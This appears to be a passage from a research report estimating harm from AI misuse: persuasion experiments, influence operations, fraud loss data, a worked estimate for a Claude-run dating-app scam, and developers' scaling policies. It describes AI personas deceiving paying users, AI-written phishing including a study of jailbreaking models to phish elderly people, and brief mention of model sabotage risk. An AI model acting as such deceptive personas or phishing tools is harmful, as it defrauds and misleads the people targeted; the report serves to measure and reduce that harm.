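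Nobody appears to have published similar data for the operations in developers' threat reports. A model can't easily supply a fake account with an audience, though it could help the account attract followers. OpenAI, for example, attributed differences in views among one batch of AI-generated posts mainly to the popularity of the accounts. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument more generally. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones.

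### How persuasive AI is when people pay attention

In an early test, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. They had GPT-3, a model now long out of date, write articles on the same topics as six real propaganda articles, which probably came from Russian or Iranian campaigns. Among people who hadn't read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

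AI propaganda was persuasive, but slightly less so than the articles propagandists had already written. Using the model's output unedited would therefore not have made each article more persuasive. When Goldstein and colleagues improved the instructions and picked the best of three outputs on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7%, slightly higher than for the original articles. But they used the survey results to pick the best outputs, and a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work.

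Later experiments studied conversations, which AI can hold with many people at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), chatbots tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised agreement by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Telling it to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, and chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims.

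Whether conversation makes AI more persuasive is still unsettled. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees fairly well with the British study's result on personalisation. On conversation, the British study probably deserves more weight because it is much larger.

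*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that each argued for one of the two leading candidates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Here too, the chatbots mainly used facts and evidence, though those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

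In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had chatbots compete with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. On a 100-point scale, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 12.9. The attributable fraction is therefore 64% if the AI replaces an ordinary person and 36% if it replaces an elite debater.

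The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. This matters for influence operations because most of their posts are short, and a two-sentence comment can't fit the roughly 37 factual claims the unrestricted AI made in an average conversation.

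Most of the effect fades, as the table shows. The experiments used different topics and measures, so the table is only a rough guide to how quickly this happens.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots arguing for a more generous immigration policy, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (discussed below) | Five weeks | 57% |
| British political issues (2025) | One month | 36–42% |
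| Elections and a ballot measure (2025), according to a summary of the *Nature* study | More than a month | About a third |
| AI against skilled people (2026) | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the last of these, the remaining effect was 1.9 points, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An operation meant to change votes would therefore be most effective if it reached people shortly before an election or repeatedly. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

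### Changing minds and prompting action

People may act without having changed their minds, contrary to what the formula at the start assumes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The chatbots increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

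An operation could therefore change behaviour without changing opinions, by getting sympathisers to act. The 2016 posts mostly reached committed Republicans and might have encouraged some of them to vote. Eady and colleagues partly tested for this with a broader measure that also counted supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party. That measure didn't show a benefit to Trump either, but it wouldn't have picked up other actions, such as donating or protesting.

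Fading also matters less when people act immediately. In the 2026 contest with skilled persuaders, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the first donation. Giving away a small bonus is easy, however, so the result may not apply to voting or large donations.

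### From a paid survey to a feed nobody follows

Participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who were given an article to read or a chatbot to talk to. People on social media can scroll past propaganda, see competing messages and may distrust an unknown account. Those who do come across propaganda often see it because they already follow people who agree with it. Each of these differences reduces the share who pay attention or change their minds.

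In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-3 article persuaded about 19 of every 100 readers. The YouTube videos in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had at most four views each. A video with four views would have persuaded fewer than one person on average, even if all four viewers had been real people who watched to the end and the video had been as persuasive as the articles.

In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates or real campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each person persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They considered the main obstacle to using chatbots at scale to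 be finding enough people willing to talk to one, because advertisements are much easier to show to millions of people.

The election experiments also differed from covert operations in that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The results could understate the effect of a covert operation, because people who expect persuasion may resist it, or overstate it, because participants had agreed to listen and the targets of a covert operation have not.

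The experiments are a better guide to operations that use private conversations. The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, who used a cloned Telegram account to talk to an activist's contacts, already had those people's attention and trust. AI might be even more persuasive there than in an experiment between strangers, but it would still affect few people unless operators gained access to many such accounts.

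### What a simulation can establish

Because real operations are hard to study, some researchers simulate them. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 10,000 citizens, each run by a language model. They ran the simulation 13 times with 1,000 simulated propagandists and 13 times without, keeping everything else the same. Compared with the runs without propagandists, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points on a 0–10 scale and support for eating insects by the same amount. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

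A simulated citizen's belief changes only after the citizen encounters a relevant post. Another use of the language model judges the post, and a fixed rule calculates the change:

change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here *p* is how persuasive the post is, *τ* is the citizen's trust in its source, *u* is how easily that citizen changes, and *r* reduces the effect of seeing the same post again. The researchers choose *λ*, the rate at which this belief can change. The direction of the change, positive or negative, is *d*, and *γ* is the judge's confidence in its assessment.

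If *p* is 0.6, *τ* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.8 and the other factors are 1, the belief moves by 0.024 points. If the researchers had set *λ* at 0.2, it would have moved by 0.048. The size of the simulated effect therefore depends directly on assumptions about how easily people change their minds, and real-world evidence would be needed to establish that. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real persuasion. The simulation also had one propagandist for every ten citizens, far more than a real operation is likely to manage on a large platform.

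A simulation can still show what follows from a set of assumptions and which measurements might mislead. In this one, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but citizens wrote nearly three times as many posts about Russia. If real campaigns behave similarly, the number of posts about a topic will be a poor measure of changes in belief. Researchers could also use the simulation to decide what data to request from platforms, or to test whether a detection method finds coordinated accounts that look ordinary individually.

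### Are the fears overblown?

Many experts were alarmed about AI and elections. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet*, which questions the more dramatic predictions, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Sceptics mainly argue that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce. They say that most of it goes unnoticed and that people who want stories that support their views can easily find them, so producing more should make little difference.

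Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also think the fears are probably exaggerated. They argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They expect AI to matter more by helping actors with few resources produce content and monitor people, and by letting governments that control AI development build their preferred views into it.

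People who are more worried point to forms of influence that don't need a large human audience for each post. Quelle and colleagues mention the "Pravda" network, which published more than 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles in 2024, possibly so that chatbots would learn from them. Articles that nobody reads could then reach the public through a chatbot's answers. Olejnik and colleagues worry about groups of AI accounts that keep stable identities and make a fringe opinion look widely shared. Neither an experiment with a single article nor a study of the 2016 election tests these possibilities.

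Opinion surveys can also miss serious harm. The operators in the Malaysian case produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. Such attacks might push someone out of public life without changing the average voter's opinion, and a random survey of 2,000 adults would probably not include any of the targets. Investigators could instead ask targets what happened to them and check whether they stopped speaking or publishing.

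Lost trust is harder to attribute. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, much of the harm would have come from publicity about the operation rather than from its posts. It would still count as realized harm, because it wouldn't have happened without the operation. A model's involvement could add to this harm without making the posts more persuasive, if it led to more alarming news coverage.

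The sceptics have the better case on mass opinion so far. Experiments show that AI can change minds when people pay attention, but few reported operations have demonstrably got that attention. This evidence is weaker for private conversations, chatbots trained on propaganda, and the harassment of individuals, because researchers have barely measured their effects. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) is still proposing a research agenda on how large amounts of AI-generated content affect democracy.

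### What would settle it

A developer knows which posts its model wrote, and a platform knows who saw them, how long they looked and what they did next. Combining these records would show how much of an operation's audience came from AI-written posts. To protect users' privacy, a trusted third party could match the posts and publish only totals. But comparing AI-written posts with an operation's other posts could be misleading, because operators may write their most important material themselves.

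A better approach would be to compare the same operation before and after it gained or lost access to a model. The DC Weekly study did this for an operation that gained access, and a ban could allow the same comparison for one that lost it. If the operators continued without AI, the fall in output and audience would show what the model had added. But if they switched to another company's model, any fall would show only how much better the original model was than its replacement.

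Platforms could test whether the posts had any effect by randomising when each user stops seeing them. Researchers can't ethically show foreign propaganda to voters at random, but a platform that has found a network could hide its posts from a random half of users immediately and from the rest two weeks later. The platform would knowingly leave some people exposed for longer, so this would be unacceptable for threats or incitement. It would be easier to justify where removal takes time anyway and the platform has to decide which users to protect first.

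Such a study would have to be very large. For an outcome that about half of people share, such as support for one of two candidates, a common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 4 / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the study has an 80% chance of finding it. Detecting a change of one percentage point takes 40,000 people per group, and detecting a change of 0.2 points takes a million. The study should include only people whose feeds would have contained the posts. If only one in ten participants would have seen them, the average effect would be a tenth as large and the study would need a hundred times as many people. Platforms have enough users for this, and in the United States, researchers could measure turnout from public records of who voted, without a survey.

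A much smaller experiment could test whether news reports about influence operations reduce trust in elections, and whether stating how few people an operation reached lessens that effect. Researchers could give one group a report about an operation, a second group the same report with a clear statement of the operation's small audience, and a third group an unrelated article, then compare the groups' trust in elections.

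## How much does AI add to losses from fraud?

Fraud is easier to measure than influence because its victims lose money. Even so, the largest published total is more than twenty times the smallest, mainly because the totals count different things. None of them separates the losses AI added from the losses criminals would have caused without AI.

### What the loss figures count

The most detailed figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, up from 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 losses, including $8.6 billion from investment scams.

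These totals include only reported losses. Thomson Reuters cites academic research suggesting that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime to anyone. If those victims lost as much on average as the ones who did, the true total for fraud would be about $118 billion, or about $28 billion if they lost a tenth as much. The lower figure is probably closer, since people who lose little have less reason to file a complaint. Thomson Reuters estimates $110 billion for cryptocurrency scams alone, but it extrapolates from $16.6 billion, the FBI's 2024 total for every kind of internet crime.

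Surveys can find unreported losses by asking a random sample of people whether they were victims, but a few large losses can dominate the result. The United States has about 260 million adults, so each respondent in a survey of 10,000 represents 26,000 people. If one respondent claims to have lost $500,000, that answer adds $13 billion to the national estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

Anterola and colleagues took their figure for the global cost of cybercrime, $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). Those three reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined two such surveys, a British one of businesses and an American one of individuals, with data on global cybersecurity spending. The total includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. It is a poor starting point for estimating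 what AI adds to fraud, because a bank that buys more security software raises the total even if none of its customers loses money.

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so analysts can count some fraud without relying on victims to report it. Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments, found that scams worldwide received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. It expects the figure to pass $17 billion as it identifies more of the scammers' wallets, its head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The FBI alone received reports of $11.4 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency that year, which suggests that the worldwide figure is still too low.

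### Complaints that mention AI

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints containing information related to AI, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

The 4.3% could be far below or far above AI's real contribution. Many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the count misses cases. But it also includes scams that would have taken the same money without AI. It may also include some that used AI only as a selling point, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

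The FBI reported $632 million in AI-related investment losses, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses. It takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap can't show it, because the gap would be the same if most investment scams used no AI.

AI-related complaints also involve larger losses, averaging about $39,900 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment scams, which are unusually costly, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints, the average loss is $145,000 for those that mention AI and $119,000 overall, a proportionally much smaller gap. Romance scam complaints that mention AI average less, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000.

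The trend in total losses doesn't show how much AI adds either. Reported losses grew faster before chatbots were in wide use (64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022) than in the next three years (21%, 33% and 26%). In dollars, however, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five. Cryptocurrency prices and victims' willingness to report also affect these totals, so the trend can't rule out a large effect from AI.

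A better estimate would combine two quantities:

share of losses added by AI = share of losses in scams that used AI × attributable fraction in those scams

Suppose AI increases losses from the scams that use it by 10%, so the attributable fraction is about 9%. If AI was used only in the frauds where the complaint mentions it, it accounts for about 0.4% of all losses. If it was used in every fraud, it accounts for about 9%, or $1.6 billion of the $17.7 billion that victims reported losing.

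In at least one kind of fraud, the share using AI seems to be very high. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. The team found interviewees through charities and survivor networks rather than by random sampling, but if the share were only 2% or 4%, it would be hard to explain why all 34 reported using AI. It is harder to estimate how much more the scammers earned by using AI.

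### What the experiments compared

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know the researchers would record their clicks.

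| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to pass email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI accounts for 78% of the clicks on its emails if the alternative is ordinary spam, but none if the alternative is emails written by human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so chance could hide a difference of more than 25 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The AI also wrote a separate email for each person, using details it found online, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

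That difference in method suggests that AI mainly makes it cheaper to research each target. An expert could do the same research, but the cost would add up quickly. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. They measured clicks rather than thefts, so the estimate depends on how many clicks would lead to a payment. The models they tested date from 2024, and current ones may well write better emails than the experts did.

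A later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), tested older people, who report the largest losses to the FBI. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. It also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the two groups got different emails and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

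Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely resembles a romance scam. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing errors and delays to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

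The participants trusted the AI more, and ten of them (46%) installed its app, compared with four (18%) who installed the human's. This gives a ratio of 2.5 and an attributable fraction of 60%, but both figures are based on a difference of only six installations. The AI and the human also recommended different apps. The AI's was a productivity app and the human's was a puzzle game, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

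The experiment is weak evidence that AI would multiply a scam's takings by 2.5. The human partners were probably worse than real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment is good evidence, though, that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly deception for a week about as well as a newly trained person, and perhaps better.

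### Why AI-linked scams earn more

Chainalysis compared the actual takings of scams that had made traceable cryptocurrency payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with those of scams that had not. According to Burns Koven, the AI-linked scams took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518.

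Chainalysis compared different operations, although The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap between them as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". If AI had caused the whole gap, it would account for 78% of what the AI-linked scams took, but the gap could have arisen in several other ways.

Large operations can afford more tools, including AI. Suppose that large scams take $4 million and small ones $400,000, whether or not they use AI. If 78% of the AI-linked scams are large but only 9% of the others are, the AI-linked scams take about $3.2 million on average and the others about $720,000. This is almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found, even though AI has no effect on losses in this example.

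Burns Koven's other comparisons suggest that the size of a scam operation explains much of the difference in takings. Scams that used phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake websites and messages) took in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. Scammers who buy in bulk were probably already running big businesses. If the purchases caused the whole difference, a phishing kit would account for an implausibly high 99.9% of its buyer's takings.

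Large scams are also easier to link to a seller, because analysts have more chances to find a payment for AI tools among thousands of transactions than among a few dozen. Some of the scams without a link undoubtedly used AI as well, since anyone can pay for a chatbot subscription with a bank card. Counting them as scams without AI has the opposite effect, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

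Burns Koven suggests that AI is making the larger scams more persuasive, but the figures fit a difference in scale better. AI-linked scams had about nine times the daily revenue of the others, but they also received about nine times as many transfers (35.1 a day, compared with 3.89), so each transfer was worth roughly $135 in both groups. We might expect more persuasive scammers to get larger payments as well as more of them. This is only a rough check, because the revenue figures are medians and the transfer figures are averages.

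Chainalysis could test the effect of AI with data it already has. It knows when each scam first paid an AI seller, so it could compare the scam's revenue in the months before and after that payment. It could then subtract the change in revenue over the same months for scams of similar size and age that first paid an AI seller later. This could still overstate the effect if scammers tend to buy AI tools when they are about to expand for other reasons.

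### Which step holds a scam back

Scammers need to contact people, gain their trust, get them to pay and launder the money. AI increases total losses only if it improves a step that was limiting the scam.

Suppose a scam's workers persuade 100 people a month to pay, and its senior staff have time to take money from 120. If AI triples the number of conversations, 300 people are ready to pay, but the senior staff can still handle only 120. The number of victims therefore rises by 20% rather than 200%. Takings could rise by more than 20% if the staff pick the 120 richest people.

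Scammers could already reach large numbers of people easily without chatbots. Burns Koven describes Lighthouse, a phishing kit that comes with hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, its users set up about 200,000 sites and attracted more than a million potential victims. AI can also translate the opening messages and make them more varied.

Building trust takes the most labour in the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, in which a worker befriends or courts the victim for weeks before steering them to a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. This is the work that language models do best, but insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and none reported that AI had completely taken over the trust-building stage.

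Chainalysis's data also suggest that human labor still limits these scams. Money flowing to them drops noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjusting for trends and seasons. Burns Koven presents this as evidence that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams slow down when staff are away, although the missing staff could be managers or money launderers rather than the people who write the messages. If AI is replacing the writers, the holiday drop should shrink over the next few years, starting with the scams that pay for AI tools.

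Payment often depends on people outside the scam. An 85-year-old retired physician who volunteered for Heiding and Lermen's study, and clicked, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A more convincing message would not have changed the bank's decision unless it had also coached him to get around it. The FBI says an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. AI can help scammers build fake investment platforms, but this saves them little. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of such a platform, with its source code, cost just over $200 online.

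Language models have little to do with laundering, which seems to be widely available to those who can pay for it. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025 and used nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). When the authorities cut off Huione, a marketplace where many launderers advertised, the sellers moved to other platforms. Authorities can still freeze money while it is being laundered, and investigators have restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

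AI therefore probably adds most to losses from scams in which conversation takes most of the effort and each payment is too small for a bank to question. The dating-app network in Anthropic's September 2026 report was one such scam.

### A worked estimate for the dating-app network

A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mainly for users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas run by Claude, and the rest were paid workers. Users had a quota for messages and matches, which they could refill by buying coins in the app. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic.

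If one person can send 60 messages an hour for eight hours a day, sending all the messages would take about 4,900 days of work, or two weeks for 350 people. The earlier estimate of 170 workers was based on a faster pace of 1,000 messages a day. Both figures estimate the labour the model replaced, not the money victims lost. Estimating those losses requires several numbers that Anthropic does not give.

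| Input | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who talked to a persona in two weeks | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Anthropic's minimum |
| Share of them who paid | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumption |
| Average payment per payer in two weeks | $20 | $60 | $150 | Assumption |
| Takings with the best substitute, as a share of takings with Claude | 100% | 80% | 40% | Assumption |
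| Interruption after the ban | Half a week | Two weeks | No return within 24 weeks | Assumption |

The central estimate of $60 per person is far below the average romance-scam loss of $40,000 in the FBI's data. That average comes from people who lost enough to file a complaint, often after weeks of pressure to send large sums. Using $40,000 here would imply that the apps took $50 million in two weeks from people buying coins to send messages.

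Without Claude, the studio would have used another company's model. Many models can do this kind of role-play, and the studio already used two others for different tasks. But it chose Claude for most of the conversations and went through resellers to get it, so we assume for the central estimate that it would have earned somewhat less with the best alternative.

The range for the interruption is based on other bans, after which some operators returned within days. This studio may have found it harder to return, because Anthropic also worked with other AI companies to disrupt the studio's use of their models and gave Apple and Google details of its apps.

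**Realized harm.** The estimate counts every payment as a loss, since users paid for conversations with real people:

25,000 people × 5% × $60 = $75,000

This figure covers only the two weeks that Anthropic describes. If the apps had taken money at the same rate for a year, the total would be about $2 million. The figure also excludes distress. Some users told the personas about serious illnesses or said they were in acute distress, and the deception continued.

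With another model, the studio would have taken 80% of $75,000, or $60,000, so Claude's contribution was $15,000. This comparison includes no cost of switching, because the studio would have built its apps around the other model from the start.

A comparison with no AI at all gives a larger figure. Hiring people at about $15 a day to send every message would have used up the entire $75,000. But a studio without AI could have done what the scam compounds do and dropped the people who seemed unlikely to pay. If it had kept 30% of the $75,000 that way, which is another assumption, AI as a whole added $52,500 to losses.

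We assume that without the ban, the studio would have continued for another 24 weeks at the same rate, taking $75,000 in each of twelve two-week periods, or $900,000 in total. With the ban, it loses two weeks and then takes $60,000 in each of the eleven remaining periods, or $660,000. The ban therefore prevented $240,000 in losses. If the studio would have lasted only another 12 weeks, the figure falls to $150,000.

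The next table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others at their central values. The first two results cover two weeks, and the last covers 24 weeks.

| Assumption changed | Realized harm | Model contribution | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $15,000 | $240,000 |
| Share who paid (2% to 10%) | $30,000 to $150,000 | $6,000 to $30,000 | $96,000 to $480,000 |
| Average payment ($20 to $150) | $25,000 to $187,500 | $5,000 to $37,500 | $80,000 to $600,000 |
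| Takings with the substitute (100% to 40%) | No change | $0 to $45,000 | $75,000 to $570,000 |
| Interruption (half a week to no return) | No change | No change | $195,000 to $900,000 |

Realized harm is most sensitive to the average payment, model contribution to the quality of the substitute, and prevented harm to the length of the interruption. These results depend on the assumed ranges. For example, if the share who paid could be as high as 20%, that share would affect realized harm more than the average payment does.

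If the assumptions all take their low values or all take their high values, realized harm ranges from $10,000 to $375,000, model contribution from zero to $225,000, and prevented harm from $2,500 to $4.5 million. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how little anyone can conclude from the number of messages alone. Even the highest figure for realized harm is modest for an operation that sent 2.36 million messages, unless it ran for much longer than two weeks.

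### Records that would replace the assumptions

Apple and Google could replace the two assumptions behind realized harm with data from their stores. The stores record each in-app purchase, so the companies could count the payers, add up the payments and subtract refunds. The date of each app's first sale would also show how long the network had been taking money. Anthropic has already told both companies who published the apps, so they know which accounts to check.

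The stores' records would be incomplete because the apps contained a hidden browser that could send users to outside payment companies. The studio could switch this browser off while a store was reviewing the app. The payment companies hold the rest of the sales records, including records of any payments that customers disputed. They and the stores would need to match their customer records to avoid counting someone who paid both ways twice.

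The substitute is harder to observe, but the studio's database may contain a useful comparison. When a user matched with a real worker, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. An investigator with access to the database could compare how many coins users spent in those chats with how many they spent in chats Claude ran. If they spent $8 per chat with the workers and $10 with Claude, that would support the 80% in the central estimate. The comparison would be fair only if the same kinds of users matched with both, and the investigator would have to subtract what the workers cost.

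Sales after the ban would show how long the interruption lasted. The stores could add up the network's sales each week, including any from new apps that sent their earnings to the same bank accounts. But if Apple and Google removed the apps soon after the ban, a fall in sales would reflect both actions. Comparing the removed apps with any that stayed up for a few more weeks would help separate the effect of losing access to Claude from that of being removed from the stores.

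## What incidents count for in scaling policies and in law

A scaling policy is a set of rules, published by a developer, on which risks require stronger safeguards or a halt as its models improve. Most of these rules depend on what a model could do, so they can require stronger safeguards before anyone has misused a model, and even many cases of misuse may not trigger a change. Laws on advanced AI also impose duties when incidents actually occur, but the American laws cover only very large harms and a few kinds of warning sign.

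### How a developer decides that safeguards must rise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, has four capability thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model could do | Part of Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on dangerous requests, and access checks for trusted users who are exempt from them |
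| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections for more uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Published assessments of its models' abilities and behaviour |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for problems |

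None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy covers fraud, influence operations or hacking. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses other harms through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and through its research on AI's effects on society. The hacking campaign GTG-1002 received Anthropic's maximum risk score but corresponds to none of the thresholds.

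Anthropic can decide that it has met a threshold before a model has caused an incident, or even before the model exists. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already met it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so meeting a threshold is a reason to take precautions but does not establish that a model has caused harm.

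OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Hacking incidents are more relevant under this framework than under Anthropic's policy, because a model can reach High by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

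OpenAI chose these categories using five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The same version of the framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones they failed. It now handles these risks through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's threat reports on influence operations describe some of those investigations, but the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that the reports could inform.

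Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. The experiments in which chatbots argued with voters are better evidence of this ability than most threat reports, because we can learn almost nothing about how persuasive a model could be from an operation with four viewers.

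Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be enough for a company to raise safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds required more subjective judgements than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but because of the subjectivity it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

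### Where a real incident enters

Misuse cases matter most in these policies as tests of safeguards. For its first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require restrictions on the model or quick action against violations, and evidence that people can't reliably get around these measures. A case can weaken such an argument even if it caused no harm. When Anthropic banned the platform that gave virologists access to Claude, the operator was back within days. This suggests that bans alone won't keep out a determined group, even if filters still block its most dangerous requests.

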